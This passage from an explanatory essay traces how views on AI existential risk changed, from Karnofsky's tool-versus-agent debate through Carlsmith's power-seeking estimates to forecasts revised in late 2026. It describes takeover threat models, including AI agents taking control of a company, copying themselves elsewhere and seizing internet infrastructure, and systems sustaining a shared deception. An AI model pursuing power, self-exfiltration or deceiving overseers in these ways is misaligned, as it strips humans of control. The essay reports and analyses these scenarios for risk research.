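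The most important reason was that he changed his mind about why so few relevant experts had endorsed the institute's arguments. In 2012 he guessed that they knew of strong counterarguments but hadn't bothered to write them down. He thought the most likely one was the distinction between tools and agents. His friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool intuitive.

Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, without having definite reasons to dismiss them. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it received a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a problem. Karnofsky saw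 no AI researchers answer the book with anything like his tool argument, which made him doubt that the distinction was important. Reports from a conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

This was good evidence that the tool argument did not explain the experts' silence, but much weaker evidence about whether the argument was sound, because researchers who had hardly considered the danger would not have used it even if it was.

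Karnofsky also gave a technical reason. He had learned more about reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and thought it might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed to make a system's reasoning extremely hard to inspect. In 2012 he had been aware of both possibilities but had thought them unlikely. He still thought tools might be feasible, but he now saw a greater risk that they would not be.

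By early 2015 Karnofsky considered the danger real, but he wasn't sure that the field still needed money after all the attention the book had brought. He became convinced that it did during 2015, as he also substantially changed his mind about how soon powerful AI might arrive. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) announced the new priority on 6 May 2016 and defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

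In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, but gave no figure for the chance of a catastrophe. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would take measures to prevent one. He still thought the stakes were high enough for even a small chance to matter. He wrote that rapid and unexpected progress could make all the risks worse by leaving society less time to prepare. He did not cite a new view of the intelligence explosion as a reason for changing his mind. The debate about agents did influence him, but he said that what he learned about the experts influenced him more.

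### Doubts about the sudden jump, 2018 to 2020

As more donors and researchers took up the problem, some began to question the arguments that had attracted them. Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described the disaster scenario that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made familiar in a 2018 London talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* In this scenario, one AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other, then receives a simple goal and pursues it in a way its makers never intended.

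Garfinkel saw no clear reason to expect such a massive jump in one system. The order of events also seemed wrong to him, because developers using machine learning usually give a system feedback throughout its training, so its behaviour takes shape as its ability grows. They do not usually build a highly capable system first and then give it a goal. Finally, he did not see why human preferences should be impossible to teach just because nobody can state them exactly. Machines learn to recognise faces from examples, even though nobody can state exactly how to do it.

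Garfinkel questioned whether early work on AI would do any good, even if AI changed the world. He argued that an Englishman in 1780 who knew that industry would transform everything could probably have done little to improve the outcome two centuries later. When Garfinkel took questions online in 2020, one reader replied that this comparison depends on a slow takeoff. The reader argued that if the first AGI became more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its design would have an enormous effect on the future.

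Garfinkel assessed the quality of the published arguments for AI risk and did not offer a probability of disaster. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published an interview with him that July, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. In the online discussion that followed, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. He still ranked AI safety and governance among the most important subjects to work on, partly because so few people worked on them.

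He credited some of the wider change in opinion to *Takeoff speeds*, a February 2018 post by Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be very fast by historical standards, since world output now takes more than 20 years to double. His main argument was that someone will build an AI that is fairly good at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it, so the weaker system will already be speeding up research and changing the economy when the stronger one arrives.

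Christiano still thought an intelligence explosion very likely, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether the world would already look very different when it came. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how things could go wrong without a sudden jump. Companies and governments might gradually hand decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as reported profits, until people can no longer steer them. Some systems might also learn to seek influence, and many could fail together during a crisis. In the invented example above, a person who expects agents would lower their risk estimate from 20.4% to 14.8%, which is still high, if Christiano persuaded them to halve the probability they give to a fast takeoff.

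It is hard to know how many people changed their minds. Garfinkel remembered a real shift in the three years before 2020, away from expecting sudden jumps and very early dates for AGI. One commenter disagreed, recalling that staff at leading organisations were already saying in the summer of 2017 that they had replaced Bostrom and Yudkowsky's model. The commenter thought that few individuals had changed their minds and that new people had arrived with different opinions. Another participant said that Garfinkel's account matched their experience better.

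Garfinkel was also uneasy about how the change had happened. He thought someone could have written Christiano's post in the mid-2000s, so people were apparently reacting to an old argument that they had overlooked. In 2018 he had warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays the same while its reasons change. He thought this could be a sign of motivated reasoning. It could also happen innocently, if the first arguments were wrong but later ones were right, so any new reason for the worry needs to be checked on its own merits.

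### Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate

Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. He shared the first version of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) in April 2021. His argument concerns systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives ("agentic planning"), and understand the world well enough to see what they could do by gaining power over people. A tool in Karnofsky's sense would not qualify, because it leaves a person to carry out the plans.

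Carlsmith divided the path to disaster into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Open Philanthropy then asked reviewers, including Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo, for their own figures. Kokotajlo had argued that a slow takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage.

| Step | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build such systems | 65% | 30% | 77% |
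| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 75% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 95% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% |
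| **All six multiplied together** | **5%** | **0.4%** | **44%** |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He called his 5% estimate subjective and highly unstable. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above the product of his six answers. He worried that dividing a scenario into many steps makes it look less likely than it is, a problem that also affects Karnofsky's argument from a chain of uncertain steps.

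The tool debate mainly affects the second step, that there will be an incentive to build planning systems. Carlsmith put this at 80%. Someone who thinks advice-only AI will satisfy nearly every customer might put it at 20%, which alone would lower Carlsmith's total from about 5% to 1.3%. The rapid spread of agents since 2024 is evidence for this step, but it could raise his total only slightly because he already considered the step likely.

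The steps do not include an intelligence explosion, but the speed of AI progress affects the fourth and fifth, because people have more chance to correct a failing system if the next one is not much more powerful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a reviewer who put the total at 0.5%, thought correction would be relatively easy unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a shared deception for a long time. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the 5% much too low and put his own figure above 77%. He thought AI would pass quickly through the stage at which a failure could do great damage and still be correctable.

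The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, 0.00002%, and assigned the third step a probability of only 0.1%. Carlsmith's argument depends on "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful and so tend to seek it. Thorstad (2026) raises a related doubt in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity. This objection would apply even if companies built only agents and those agents improved rapidly.

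Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% about a year after releasing the report, according to a later summary, *Power seeking AI and existential risk*. He announced the change in a one-line note that gave no reason and didn't connect the increase to either debate.

### What surveys have asked

The best-known survey question about an intelligence explosion is now mainly of historical interest. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. The team asked some of them how likely a version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

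About 12% of those who answered said Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was "quite likely" to be right, 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". Half therefore thought it had at least a roughly even chance of being right. In the same survey, the median estimate of the chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. The median was also 5% in a larger survey that AI Impacts ran in 2023. These figures do not show how much of the 5% comes from fear of an intelligence explosion, and the question about Good's argument did not cover whether the AI would be an agent.

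Between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts on various global risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, superforecasters gave about 2% and AI experts about 12%. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, brought the two groups' estimates only slightly closer.

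Both groups underestimated the speed of progress. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. That is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' forecasts of when AI will advance. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on what AI does and how people respond.

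The most direct question about acceleration comes from *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025), a small pilot survey that METR ran with the same institute. The respondents were eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", the computing power that developers would need, using older algorithms, to match a newer model. If a new model uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold.

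METR asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would mean progress three times as fast.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

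The second row suggests that much of the disagreement over acceleration was about what AI would soon be able to do. Once the superforecasters assumed that AI could carry out long research projects, their estimates came close to the experts'. The groups still differed when they assumed instead that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the eight experts thought threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

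The groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed that progress had become three or ten times as fast. The experts generally thought such progress would mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects. Cotra found a similar division in her February 2026 essay on how fast the physical world would change.

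The survey had only 18 participants, so one or two different answers could have moved these medians considerably. METR called the results suggestive and said the experts were not representative of AI specialists. The survey also predated the evidence that led many forecasters to revise their estimates in late 2026.

### The September warning and the November revisions

On 28 September 2026, *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reported on a white paper whose contributors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks. They warned that AI able to automate its own development could make a year's advances in a few weeks. They estimated that once models match expert researchers, one developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top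 human researchers.

Their forecast was conditional, and they called an explosion far from certain. Computing shortages, diminishing returns, slow training runs or tasks that resist automation could all prevent one. The group asked governments to learn more about automated AI research and to create ways of slowing or pausing it. It also suggested independent evaluators and compulsory incident reports. Some of its members lead AI companies, so they had seen evidence that outsiders had not, but they also had an interest in how governments would regulate their work.

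Several forecasters changed their estimates after METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The next day Cotra called the finding the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that progress is already twice as fast as it used to be, and that each advance worth one year at the old pace speeds up the next by 50%. The first would take six months, the second four, the third less than three, and so on. With this compounding, six years' worth of progress would take about 16 months. If the acceleration were instead a one-time gain from a new training method, the same progress would take three years. Cotra's word "naive" is therefore important, and METR's published data are not yet enough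 to distinguish between the two cases.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made the most detailed revision. That scenario, published in 2025, described AI automating all programming and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group's forecasts moved several times in 2026:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the climb from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.
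- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is AI so useful that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers before it gave up using AI for programming. AI agents had improved faster than the group expected.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made the dates only slightly earlier.
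- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

Three months before the November revision, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had estimated a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group said METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. They interpreted the report as showing that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by then had been less than 4%. The group also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

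Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of predicting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. If progress continued at its recent pace without accelerating further, one would arrive by the end of 2027. Extrapolating staff's reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. When they also required a match with a lower estimate for May, the predicted date moved later, because many of the fastest histories had been accelerating too steeply.

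Most of these methods therefore point to the same 18 months, but they are not independent. Several start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own data, and would all be wrong if AI had contributed much less to the acceleration than METR thinks. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent. It admitted that its modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion. It called its analysis of why the old model had failed highly preliminary.

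### Christiano's new forecast

Christiano's forecast drew particular attention because he had argued for a gradual takeoff and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. In an interview that Patel (2026) published on 16 November as *Paul Christiano*, he said that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without serious precautions. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slowed down.

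*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives two of the board member's reasons. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR had found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Both concern the speed of progress, but his account of the danger also depends on agents. As Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a large group of AI agents inside a company might take control of the company, copy themselves elsewhere and seize the infrastructure that runs on the internet. Häggström himself was coming to think that enormous changes might be months away.

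The 10% is hard to compare with Christiano's earlier figures. His April 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of an AI takeover covered all future years, not just the next one, so he could expect much more danger soon without having greatly changed his long-run estimate. His new forecast is also consistent with his case for a gradual takeoff. He had always thought an intelligence explosion likely, and AI had been speeding up programming and research for some time before he decided that one might be close.

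The one-in-three figure applies only if development does not slow down, whereas the 10% allows for a slowdown. Dividing 10% by one in three gives 30%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the risk of takeover if superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, understood Christiano to put the chance of disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

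Poor security was central to Christiano's case for acting before the evidence was conclusive. According to Constantin, he claimed that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a company paused a dangerous model, a rival country might steal the methods and continue. He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them, which he expected to take months and possibly a year. He acknowledged that few people shared this view.

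### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic had to make a similar judgement under its own safety policy. Cotra describes the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in the version that took effect in July 2026. It has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
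2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to extra computing power or other causes.

The first condition concerns how fast the models improve, not how much code staff write. Comparing today's pace with an unusually slow earlier period would make the acceleration look larger. The second condition raises the disputed question of whether AI or additional chips caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, though "plausibly" is a fairly low standard of proof.

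In a securities filing at the start of November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that the company had probably already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

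Anthropic's statement and METR's estimate therefore support each other less than they may appear to. METR estimated how fast the models had already improved, while Anthropic said the threshold was met based on its expectations, which the rule allows as an alternative to observation. The threshold also measures the speed of improvement rather than danger, so meeting it does not commit Anthropic to any particular probability of catastrophe.

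### Forecasters who were less convinced

METR's finding surprised some people who already took a rapid intelligence explosion seriously. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thought the surprise showed that others had been slow to believe what OpenAI and Anthropic were already saying about their progress.

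But he also thought some of them were now overreacting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, whereas the AI Futures Project considered it likely. He warned that small changes in an accelerating trend can move its predicted dates a long way. He argued that a sensible plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

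Ege Erdil, who had helped estimate the returns to software research in 2024, was more doubtful. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo that appeared on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that even 20% was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty with it.

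They also disagreed about how AI would treat people once it far outnumbered and outthought them, and about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem kind. In the invented example, these are disagreements about the figures within the four cases, and settling the question of speed would not resolve them.

Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. For 2027, the year Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, Erdil predicted AI that could beat any video game sold on the large online store Steam and robots that could fold laundry at roughly human speed.
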